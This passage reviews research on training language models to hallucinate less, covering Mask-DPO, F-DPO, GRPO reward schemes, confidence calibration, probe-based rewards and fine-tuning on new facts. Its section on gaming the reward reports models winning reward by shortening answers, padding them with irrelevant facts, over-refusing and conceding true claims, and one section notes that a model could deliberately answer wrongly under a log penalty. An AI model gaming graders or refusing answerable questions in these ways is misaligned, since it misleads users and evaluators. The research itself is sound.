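In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one affect training. They sampled 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model, and used a detector called ANAH-v2 to mark each sentence as correct or false. For each question, they used the answer with the highest share of correct sentences as the preferred one and the answer with the lowest share as the rejected one. They tested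 the trained model on 177 questions about topics that the training data did not cover.

With masking, the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 labeled correct rose from 49% to 78%, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO. The share of true claims measured by FActScore, which was not used in training, rose much less, from 19% to 26%, compared with 23% for ordinary DPO. Masking helped on both measures, but the much larger gain on ANAH-v2, which labeled the training data, suggests that the model partly learned to produce what ANAH-v2 labels correct.

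The training had mixed effects on other skills. Accuracy fell from 53% to 48% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by one to two points on two programming tests. It rose by about one point on school arithmetic and by five on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

### Swapping pairs that reward a false answer

People who compare answers sometimes prefer the false one, and ordinary preference training then rewards the model for making things up. For example, a user who does not look up *Ostrander*, an invented case, may well choose the answer that cites it over one that admits to knowing of no case.

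*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer in a public preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then subtracts a margin *λ* from the bracket in the loss for each pair whose preferred answer is factual and whose rejected answer is hallucinated. With the recommended *λ* = 100, and *β* = 0.1 as in the example above, such a pair starts with a loss of about 10 instead of 0.69. In ordinary DPO, the training signal weakens as the model learns to favor the preferred answer. The margin keeps that signal near its maximum for much longer.

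The F-DPO experiments trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion weights on 45,000 preference pairs, some of which contained errors that a language model had deliberately inserted. GPT-4o-mini then scored answers to held-out prompts for factuality from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. F-DPO reduced Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084. Ordinary DPO reduced it to 0.302, F-DPO's swapping alone to 0.280, and its margin alone to 0.150, so the margin accounted for most of the reduction. Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse than before training, while F-DPO improved six and made the smaller of the two Gemma models slightly worse.

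The size of Qwen3-8B's improvement is hard to interpret, partly because GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they also penalized harm as well as falsehood. In one published example, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave the compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the request was illegal and unethical, and gave a partial refusal 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore come from more refusals.

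The choice of prompts matters even more. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in only about 14 of 805 answers before F-DPO training (a rate of 0.017) and in about 24 after it (0.030). Its helpfulness score fell slightly, from 8.2 to 8.0, whereas on the held-out prompts it rose from 4.8 to 7.1. The AlpacaEval hallucination rate fell for four of the seven models and rose for three, mostly by a handful of answers.

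### Combining weak detectors for summaries

When a model summarizes a document, the detector can compare the summary with the document. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used two error-prone metrics that take little compute. One measures how close the summary is to the source in meaning, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. They kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. Many pairs consisted of a model's two most probable summaries. Because these were nearly identical, the model had little to learn from them except the factual difference.

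They trained four models and tested each on news articles and Reddit posts with AlignScore, a metric they had not used to label the training data. Every model's score rose on both datasets. BART, an older model with 0.4 billion weights, went from 62 to 87 on news, while a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights went only from 82.5 to 83.2. Agreement between the metrics helped. When they used only the similarity metric to choose between near-identical summaries, a small Llama model's score on news fell by a point, but with both metrics and the filter it rose by nearly three.

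The summaries also lost detail. When ChatGPT judged overall quality, it preferred the summaries from before this training more often than the new ones in seven of the eight comparisons. According to Ye and colleagues, the new summaries were more abstract and left out details that risked being wrong.

### Fewer claims or better ones

DPO can unintentionally train a model to write shorter answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the more accurate of two answers is often the shorter one because it lacks the false statements. The model can then lower its loss by writing less. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes methods of this kind more broadly for favoring accuracy over completeness and making models too cautious.

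Counting true and false claims separately shows how far this applies. The table gives the average number of each per biography before and after training. The rows are not comparable with each other because the models and checkers differ.

| Experiment | True claims | False or unsupported claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, from Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 → 19.9 | 6.4 → 4.1 | 75% → 83% |
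| Lin and colleagues, accuracy pairs only | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 | 45% → 47% |
| Gu and colleagues | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 | 30% → 39% |
| Amatya and colleagues, FLAME on an 8B model | 12.0 → 10.6 | 15.6 → 12.9 | 35% → 34% |

Mask-DPO reduced false claims by 52% and true claims by 28%, so the model avoided about 3.5 false claims for every true one it lost. If the model had simply stopped writing sooner, both would have fallen by about the same proportion. In the FLAME run on an 8B model, false claims fell by 17% and true claims by 12%, and the average share of true claims did not improve.

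Some of the remaining claims are also harder for a checker to fault, but they tell the reader little. Gu and colleagues show two answers about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant. The untrained model wrote that people believed it brought good fortune, health and prosperity. The trained model wrote that its exact purpose "is not well-documented", even though the reference text describes the pendant as a fertility symbol.

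Developers can prevent the shortening, as Chen and colleagues did by using only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most about 10%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The share of true claims rose from 45% to 68%, and the number of true claims per answer rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7. Yet GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 38% of the time, down from 51% after the supervised stage that preceded DPO.

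One likely reason is that a claim can be true but irrelevant. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the count, measured accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions for every model that answered at length, including the untrained one. A model can raise a count-based score by padding its answer with safe facts almost as easily as by keeping it short.

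These averages do not measure the share of responses that contain an error. After Mask-DPO, biographies still contained an average of about 15 claims that FActScore marked as unsupported. Even if many of those claims are true, almost every biography probably contained an error.

### Do the gains reach topics nobody flagged?

Tian and colleagues' models became more accurate even about people who were not in the training data. Learning Mary Wollstonecraft's birthplace does not help a model with anyone else's, so the improvement must come from something more general, such as better recall of facts the model already has or more caution about facts it lacks.

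Lin and colleagues give an example of such caution. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model trained for helpfulness alone wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the one trained on both kinds of pairs wrote a short one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a well-known actor. These are only two cases, but they show the pattern a developer would want, in which the model writes less about people it has learned less about.

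Gu and colleagues tested what helps the gain carry over to new topics. Training on one question from each of 2,682 topics gave 69% correct sentences on new topics, while training on three questions from each of 894 topics gave 65%. A developer who can check only a limited number of flagged answers should therefore probably cover many topics. Training on topics similar to the test topics also helped, but most of the gain did not depend on it. When the training topics were split by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the test topics, the more similar half gave 73% and the less similar half 69%, compared with about 71% for two random halves.

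They conclude that the training changes how knowledge is organized inside the model, rather than only making good answers more likely. Their evidence is that the trained model stays ahead even when the detector picks the best of many answers from each model. But the lead shrinks from 23 points with one answer to 13 with the best of 256, and the untrained model's best answer out of 16 scored higher than a single answer from the trained model. Much of the training's effect may therefore be to make the model give, on the first try, the kind of answer it could already write.

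F-DPO raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 50% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47%. The model had to pick the one true answer from a list, which is easier than writing one, so these results may not carry over to open questions.

The least favorable result comes from Amatya and colleagues, who trained the same 8B Llama with five published methods and tested all five versions in the same way. Two of the methods, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from fixed sets of labeled answers, as DPO does, while the other three reward freshly sampled answers. Neither FLAME nor FactAlign significantly improved accuracy on any of four tests. On SimpleQA, FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18% to 21.5%, but the model also declined more often, and its accuracy on all questions did not rise. Amatya and colleagues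 ran each method only once, trained small adapters instead of the full model, and used less training than the original work. They did not test Tian and colleagues' method, Mask-DPO or F-DPO. Their result is a reason to doubt that FLAME's gains transfer easily to another model, but it does not show that preference training on detected errors fails in general.

### Laboratory errors and reported errors

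In all of these experiments, the researchers chose questions, often ones that Wikipedia can answer, had a model write several answers, and checked every claim. The developer of a released assistant instead gets scattered flags from users, who check few claims and miss convincing errors. For *Ostrander*, the developer would have one flagged answer and would still need to generate and check others to build a preference pair.

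Artificial errors may also be poor substitutes for real ones. Some of the false answers in F-DPO's data are correct answers to which a language model added two or three mistakes. These may differ from the mistakes the trained model makes by itself, and Gu and colleagues found that the source of the training text matters. After training, 78% of sentences were correct when the pairs were built from the model's own answers, compared with 59% when they were built from another model's answers.

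A developer would repeat the cycle, since each new version of a model makes new errors, but most of these experiments include only one round of training. FactAlign is an exception because it collects fresh answers from the model as training proceeds. When Amatya and colleagues ran FactAlign for three rounds on a two-billion-parameter model, the model's combined score for accuracy and detail fell by 2.6 points, though they had left out part of the original training data.

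The researchers also tested their models right after training, without training them further for anything else. A model that has learned to respond that it cannot identify a precedent could stop doing so after its next update, particularly if that update rewards long, detailed answers, as helpfulness training does.

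## Experiments with reinforcement learning that rewards true answers and admitted ignorance

Most of the preference pairs described above came from answers that a model wrote before training, which resemble its current answers less and less as training changes it. Reinforcement learning uses new answers throughout, so it always targets the current model's errors, and this may also affect how much the model forgets. The developer sets the rewards for a true answer, a false answer and an admission of ignorance, and the model's behavior depends heavily on them.

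### One training step

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. An example is the luggage question, changed so that a real precedent exists.

1. The model writes a group of answers, here four. One cites the real precedent, one admits to knowing of none, and two cite invented cases such as *Ostrander*.
2. A grader scores each answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an admission of ignorance and −1 for a false answer, so the scores are 1, 0, −1 and −1.
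3. Training subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, *A*. Here the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation 0.83, so the advantages are 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90.
4. Training shifts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

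Two brakes keep each shift small. Training maximizes

average of min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* ) − *β* × drift

where the average covers every word of every answer. For each word, *ρ* is its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the answer, and "clip" confines *ρ* to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a word in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. The drift term measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and *β* sets the price of moving.

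Because GRPO scores answers relative to their group, the value of "I don't know" depends on the question. In the example, abstaining scores above the average because the model is wrong more often than right. If two of the four answers had been right and one wrong, the average would have been 0.25, and training would have made abstaining less likely. Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose in groups without a right answer and fell in groups that contained one.

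With a grader that gives −1 to everything except a right answer, the admission of ignorance and the two invented cases would all get the same advantage, −0.58. If no answer in the group were right, all four would score the same and the model would learn nothing from the question.

### Points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

Other projects used different scores. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives one point for refusing to answer and two for answering correctly. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a refusal only a tenth of a point. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives full marks to any answer in which a checker finds no error, including "I don't know". As with the exam penalties discussed earlier, each set of scores implies a level of confidence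 above which answering earns a higher expected score than abstaining.

| Scores | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Ren and colleagues, final answer only | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

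Wei and colleagues used TruthRL to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web documents. When the model could read the documents, false answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training with right-or-wrong grading instead produced more right answers (60.3%), but the model almost stopped abstaining and 39.5% of its answers were false. Without documents, the model trained with TruthRL learned to stop guessing but gained no knowledge. Averaged over four sets of questions, its false answers fell from 53% to 20.5%, while its right answers slipped from 32% to 31%.

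They also varied the score for abstaining. At +0.5, which moves the threshold for answering to 75%, false answers fell further, to 15.8%, but right answers fell to 50.5%. The model lost about 1.7 right answers for each additional error it avoided. At −0.5, 26.9% of answers were false.

Ren and colleagues also reward the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They use GPT-4o-mini to split the reasoning into claims and check them against a knowledge base, then add the fraction of supported claims to the score. On 300 SimpleQA questions, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% after training, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of correct answers stayed at five.

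Checking the reasoning contributed little to this improvement. When rewarded only for correct formatting and supported reasoning, the model answered 80.7% of the questions wrongly, more than before training. When rewarded for formatting and the final answer but not the reasoning, it answered 60.7% wrongly, close to the full method's result. On a Chinese version of the test, leaving out the reasoning check lowered the error rate from 58% to 41%, mainly because the model refused to answer more often.

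The thresholds in the table apply to a model that has fully adapted to its scores, and these models had not. Ren and colleagues' model was right on about 2% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, so it should have refused nearly every question, but it still attempted 59%.

### Scoring long answers

A long answer can be partly true, so a developer must also choose whether to score the whole answer or each claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues score the whole answer, using a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training question. A 32-billion-parameter model compares the answer with relevant passages from these pages and gives 1 point if it finds no contradiction, or 0 if it finds any.

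Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on questions from real conversations with chatbots. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 62% to 37.5%, compared with 53% after DPO. Biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). This is a much better tradeoff between removing false claims and keeping correct ones than Mask-DPO achieved.

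On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, the trained model abstained 55% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and its right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a best guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had kept its knowledge while learning to withhold doubtful answers. The reward does not favor a right answer over "I don't know". The model keeps answering because the drift penalty holds it close to its starting version, which rarely abstained.

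*Ostrander* shows a weakness in this design. A checker that looks only for contradictions may well pass an invented case, because no web page mentions it. Requiring support for claims, as VeriScore does, would catch the case but would also reject some true claims.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) score individual claims instead in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. In their method, RLFH, the model splits its own answer into claims and compares each with reference documents. It labels each claim correct, hedged but correct, vague, hedged but wrong, or wrong, and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5. RLFH assigns the truth score to the last word of the claim. This separates true statements from false ones much as Mask-DPO does.

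The gains were smaller. In biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, false claims fell from 12.5 to 11.0 and true ones from 17.6 to 17.3. On questions that require combining facts, true claims rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and false ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1. The model being trained is also the judge, so the standard can shift during training.

### Rewarding honest confidence

An assistant could also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

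*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states its confidence as *q*. The expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

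Some penalties for misplaced confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs. The model trained with RLCR answered 62% of questions correctly, about the same as the one trained with right-or-wrong grading (63%). But its average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On six other sets of questions, the RLCR model's gap was 0.21, down from 0.40 before training.

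RLCR thus leaves most wrong answers in place but attaches a warning to them. This still reduces hallucination in the strict sense, and a developer can withhold answers below any chosen confidence level without retraining the model.

### Does training for reasoning raise hallucination?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, usually by rewarding them for solving mathematics and programming problems. This can make models worse at admitting ignorance. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that models trained this way refused very few unanswerable questions. When unanswerable mathematics problems made up 10% of the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on one test rose from 1% to 81%. Adding these problems usually caused only a modest loss of accuracy on answerable ones.

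Whether reasoning models also know less seems to depend on how developers train them. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with versions or close relatives that lacked the reasoning training, using SimpleQA and an easier set of trivia questions, TriviaQA.

- Four models had learned from examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. All four improved on both tests. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, got 28.5% of SimpleQA right, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3.
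- Three models had gone through reinforcement learning without such examples. All three got worse on TriviaQA, one of them falling from 45% to 15.5%.
- Five models had only imitated the reasoning of stronger models. Their average accuracy over the two tests fell by between 0.4 and 9.6 points.

These figures measure only right answers, so they don't separate false answers from refusals. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) measured false answers and judgments directly, and found far more of them on three tests after reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. It traced most of 200 sampled errors to mistaken reasoning steps, which a reward for the final answer alone does not penalize. Damani and colleagues found that training with a right-or-wrong reward also widened the gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, from 0.40 to 0.46.

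There is less evidence for 2026 models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but says this is disputed for models with complete post-training. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which concerns small reasoning models, assumes the increase and cites work from 2025. Rankings of current frontier models do not establish whether reasoning training increases hallucination, because the models differ in many other ways too.

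Reasoning models need not have high error rates. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, although both reason before answering. *REIN* (2026) trains reasoning models to review their reasoning before answering, and rewards abstention when none of several attempts is right. Its measure of hallucination fell by 58–72%, while the models answered 86–91% of questions. The increase in errors after reasoning training therefore probably comes more from what developers reward than from reasoning itself.

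### Probes as graders

A grader that searches the web for every claim is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced it during training with probes that read a model's internal activity. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

The probes first needed labeled examples. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, extracted about five million claims from them and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and lacked enough evidence or gave conflicting verdicts on the rest. Four probes then learned to imitate Gemini's judgments:

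- The localization probe finds where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it at 70% or more.
- The correction probe estimates whether a correction replaces the error with something true.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right statement.

When the classification probe flags a claim, the model is prompted separately to maintain, retract or correct the claim in a short passage. For *Ostrander*, it could insist that the case exists, say it cannot confirm the case, or say the case does not exist and name a real one. Before training, Gemma tried to correct 48% of its false claims, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions.

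In training, the model writes 32 such passages for each flagged claim and learns from how their scores compare. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each passage, and the correction or retraction probe scores it from the copy's internal activity. The model in training can therefore raise its score only by changing the text, not by changing its own internal activity.

The reward for a correction can reach 0.95, while the reward for a retraction can reach only about 0.65, because retracting is easier. Gemma also judges the passages, scoring vague ones 0 and unreadable ones −0.2. Using the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000.

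### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than in the original model. The averages in their detailed results show how the parts add up:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model's first drafts | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With repairs placed in the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
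| After subtracting the claims repaired | 7.4 | 13 points |

The first 10 points come from better first drafts. Training rewarded only the repairs, so learning to repair flagged claims made the model less likely to write false ones in the first place. A developer would hope for this generalization, though it is modest.

The largest part of the drop, 35 points, comes from inserting each repair directly after the flagged claim. With its own correction in context, the model writes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. It also makes slightly fewer claims overall (59 instead of 64), but that accounts for little of the drop. In-context correction works even without training, as the original Gemma had about 31% fewer hallucinations with the same probes and in-text repairs.

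The last 13 points come from the repairs. The probes flag about 5.4 of the remaining 9.6 false claims, and the model corrects or retracts 3.1 of those. It also changes about 0.9 true claims that the probes flagged by mistake, which leaves a net gain of 2.2. A retracted claim counts as repaired even though the false sentence stays in the text beside its retraction.

When Prasad and colleagues kept the repairs out of the running text, the reduction was 31% with one repair per claim. The 58% reduction used the best of 32 attempts. Judging from their data, using the best of 32 without in-text repairs would give a reduction of about 33%.

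A developer who released the trained weights without the probes would therefore get only the 10% reduction. The other 48 points require running the probes while the model writes. Training also contributes to those 48 points, because the trained model repairs claims much better than the original.

Supervised fine-tuning on the repairs collected for the probes reduced hallucinations less than reinforcement learning did. In a single run, it reduced them by 39% with in-text repairs and 10% without, and first drafts did not improve. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so some of its mistakes may appear in both, although the team checked more than 500 examples by hand.

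### How models game the reward

Training makes higher-scoring answers more common, including those that score well without informing the reader. The simplest way for a model to do this is to write less. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a model trained with *β* at 0.001 earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers, and that raising *β* to 0.003 prevented this. The safe value probably varies by model, since their main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and maintained its AlpacaEval score.

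Wang and colleagues give a long answer 1 point only if every claim in it has support, and subtract up to 0.2 for thin content. Despite this penalty, Qwen3-4B's biographies shrank from an average of 16.6 claims to 8.0 after training. The share of biographies without an error rose from 5% to 44%, but a refusal counts as error-free, and human reviewers found that the model refused about 30% of the questions. The accuracy of the claims it did make rose from 29% to 76%, so it had learned more than just to refuse. In a run with their other model, MiMo-7B, hallucination on TriviaQA dropped within the first 40 steps, and accuracy rose substantially only afterwards, which suggests that it is easier for a model to learn caution than correctness.

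Models can also become vague. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used VeriScore's share of supported claims as the reward, Qwen3-8B learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace details with generalities. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under a binary reward that judged the whole answer as right or wrong. Rewarding the share of claims without contradictions also produced less relevant statements, and a factuality rating from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the grader's stylistic biases. The binary reward worked best, perhaps because adding safe sentences doesn't increase it.

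Over-abstention is harder to prevent, because some abstention is the goal. RLFH rewards informative sentences, but the share of biography requests its Qwen model answered still fell from 73% to 59%. Wei and colleagues tested for excessive caution with school arithmetic problems, which their training had not covered. A model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed declined 91% of the problems, while the TruthRL model declined 3% and got slightly more right than before training. Penalizing refusals does not solve the problem. When Ren and colleagues scored each refusal −1, refusals rose at first, but the model later learned to guess, and its error rate on SimpleQA returned to 79%.

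In *Features as Rewards*, retracting a false claim was easier for the model than correcting it. After 60 training steps, the model correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught and corrected fewer than 3%. Training lowered the reward for retracting whenever retractions exceeded 40% of repairs. By step 360, the model was correcting 13% to 20% of the false claims caught.

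A model may also learn to write answers that only one particular grader scores well, but when Wei and colleagues had three different models grade the same TruthRL answers, the hallucination rate stayed between 18% and 20%. Prasad and colleagues found that the number of claims in first drafts held steady and that Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 51% of the time, so the gain did not come from saying less. A weak grader can still make hallucination worse. When Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written ratings as the reward in an earlier version of their experiment, the model hallucinated more.

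Their safeguards did not stop the trained model from abandoning true claims that the probes flagged by mistake. The original model defended such claims about 38% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. Training did not reward defending a claim, so the model learned to concede whenever the probes flagged one. In about 3% of answers with in-text repairs, a mistaken repair disrupted the rest of the answer. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model began to describe it, then said it knew of no such case, and kept alternating between discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

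## Experiments that correct single facts in the weights

Rewarding true answers doesn't supply the correct fact, but a developer could include it in a training example, for instance by training the assistant on a real precedent about lost luggage. The right method depends on whether the model lacks the fact, fails to recall it or has learned something false in its place.

### Missing, unrecalled or wrongly learned

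Repeated questioning, the usual test for a missing fact, can overlook facts that the model holds. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They trained a probe to judge whether an answer was right, then ranked the answers by the probe's scores and by the model's output probabilities. They measured knowledge by how often right answers ranked above wrong ones. The probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the output probabilities did, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

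When the model already stores a fact, better recall may be enough. Calderon and colleagues found that letting reasoning models think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they did not store.

Probes are less useful for facts that the model learned wrongly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. A model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago may use this link to say both that he studied there, which is correct, and that he was born there, which is wrong. Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. They classed an error as resting on a learned association if blocking changed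 the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers.

Detectors that read Llama-3-8B's internal signals scored 0.86–0.93 at separating right answers from errors that did not rest on an association, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For errors that did rest on an association, they scored only 0.48–0.69. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the errors without an association and 33% of those with one, so it suits missing facts better than false associations. False associations made up about three in ten errors about the most popular subjects.

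Models sometimes answer wrongly even when they know the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong person in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so training it on those facts would teach it nothing new.

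### Training on facts the model does not know

The main experiment on adding facts comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had completed pre-training but not post-training, and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all, and sorted the facts into four categories:

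| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | It is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | It is never right, but some random samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on questions about other subjects. No test fact appeared in the training data, so a fall in accuracy meant the model was failing questions it could previously have answered.

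The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm up to that point, but they lowered accuracy as the model learned them. When half the training set was unknown facts, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of it was unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall and from 96% to 56% on highly known facts.

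A simple equation accounts for most of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and *U* is the same fraction for unknown examples. If the unknown facts it has learned make up a tenth of the training set, accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from training, though by less than half as much. For example, learning where a place is located could make the model more likely to be wrong about who founded a company.

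Stopping training early prevents this damage mostly by keeping the model from learning the new facts, which defeats the purpose of a correction. It works better for facts the model already partly knows. Training only on "maybe known" facts gave the best peak accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Flagged errors on questions the model sometimes answers correctly may therefore be the most useful for fine-tuning.

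For unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the right answer with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions, 62% of them correctly. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% and right ones from 43% to 36%. Longer training also stopped reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered.

### Why learning new facts damages old ones

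*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

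The 2024 experiment suggested that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught the model the countries of invented places, which had either plausible names such as "Bergadena" or random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training with a million plausible names, but by at most 4 with a million codes. At 10,000 facts, names that mixed real fragments with parts of codes caused intermediate losses. These losses were larger when the model's representations of the names were closer to those of real cities.

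This is good evidence for interference, because the model learned to answer the same number of unfamiliar questions in each case. It doesn't fully rule out a learned habit of guessing, since a model could learn to guess only about subjects that look like codes. Both explanations could also be true. Interference between similar names does not obviously explain the errors on unrelated kinds of question in the 2024 experiment.

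Models may be able to learn new facts without losing old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. They then trained it on the full set of known and new facts, with a penalty whenever its word probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty, but lost only about 2 points on old ones. Penalizing changes to the weights or training a small adapter worked much less well. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between words, also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

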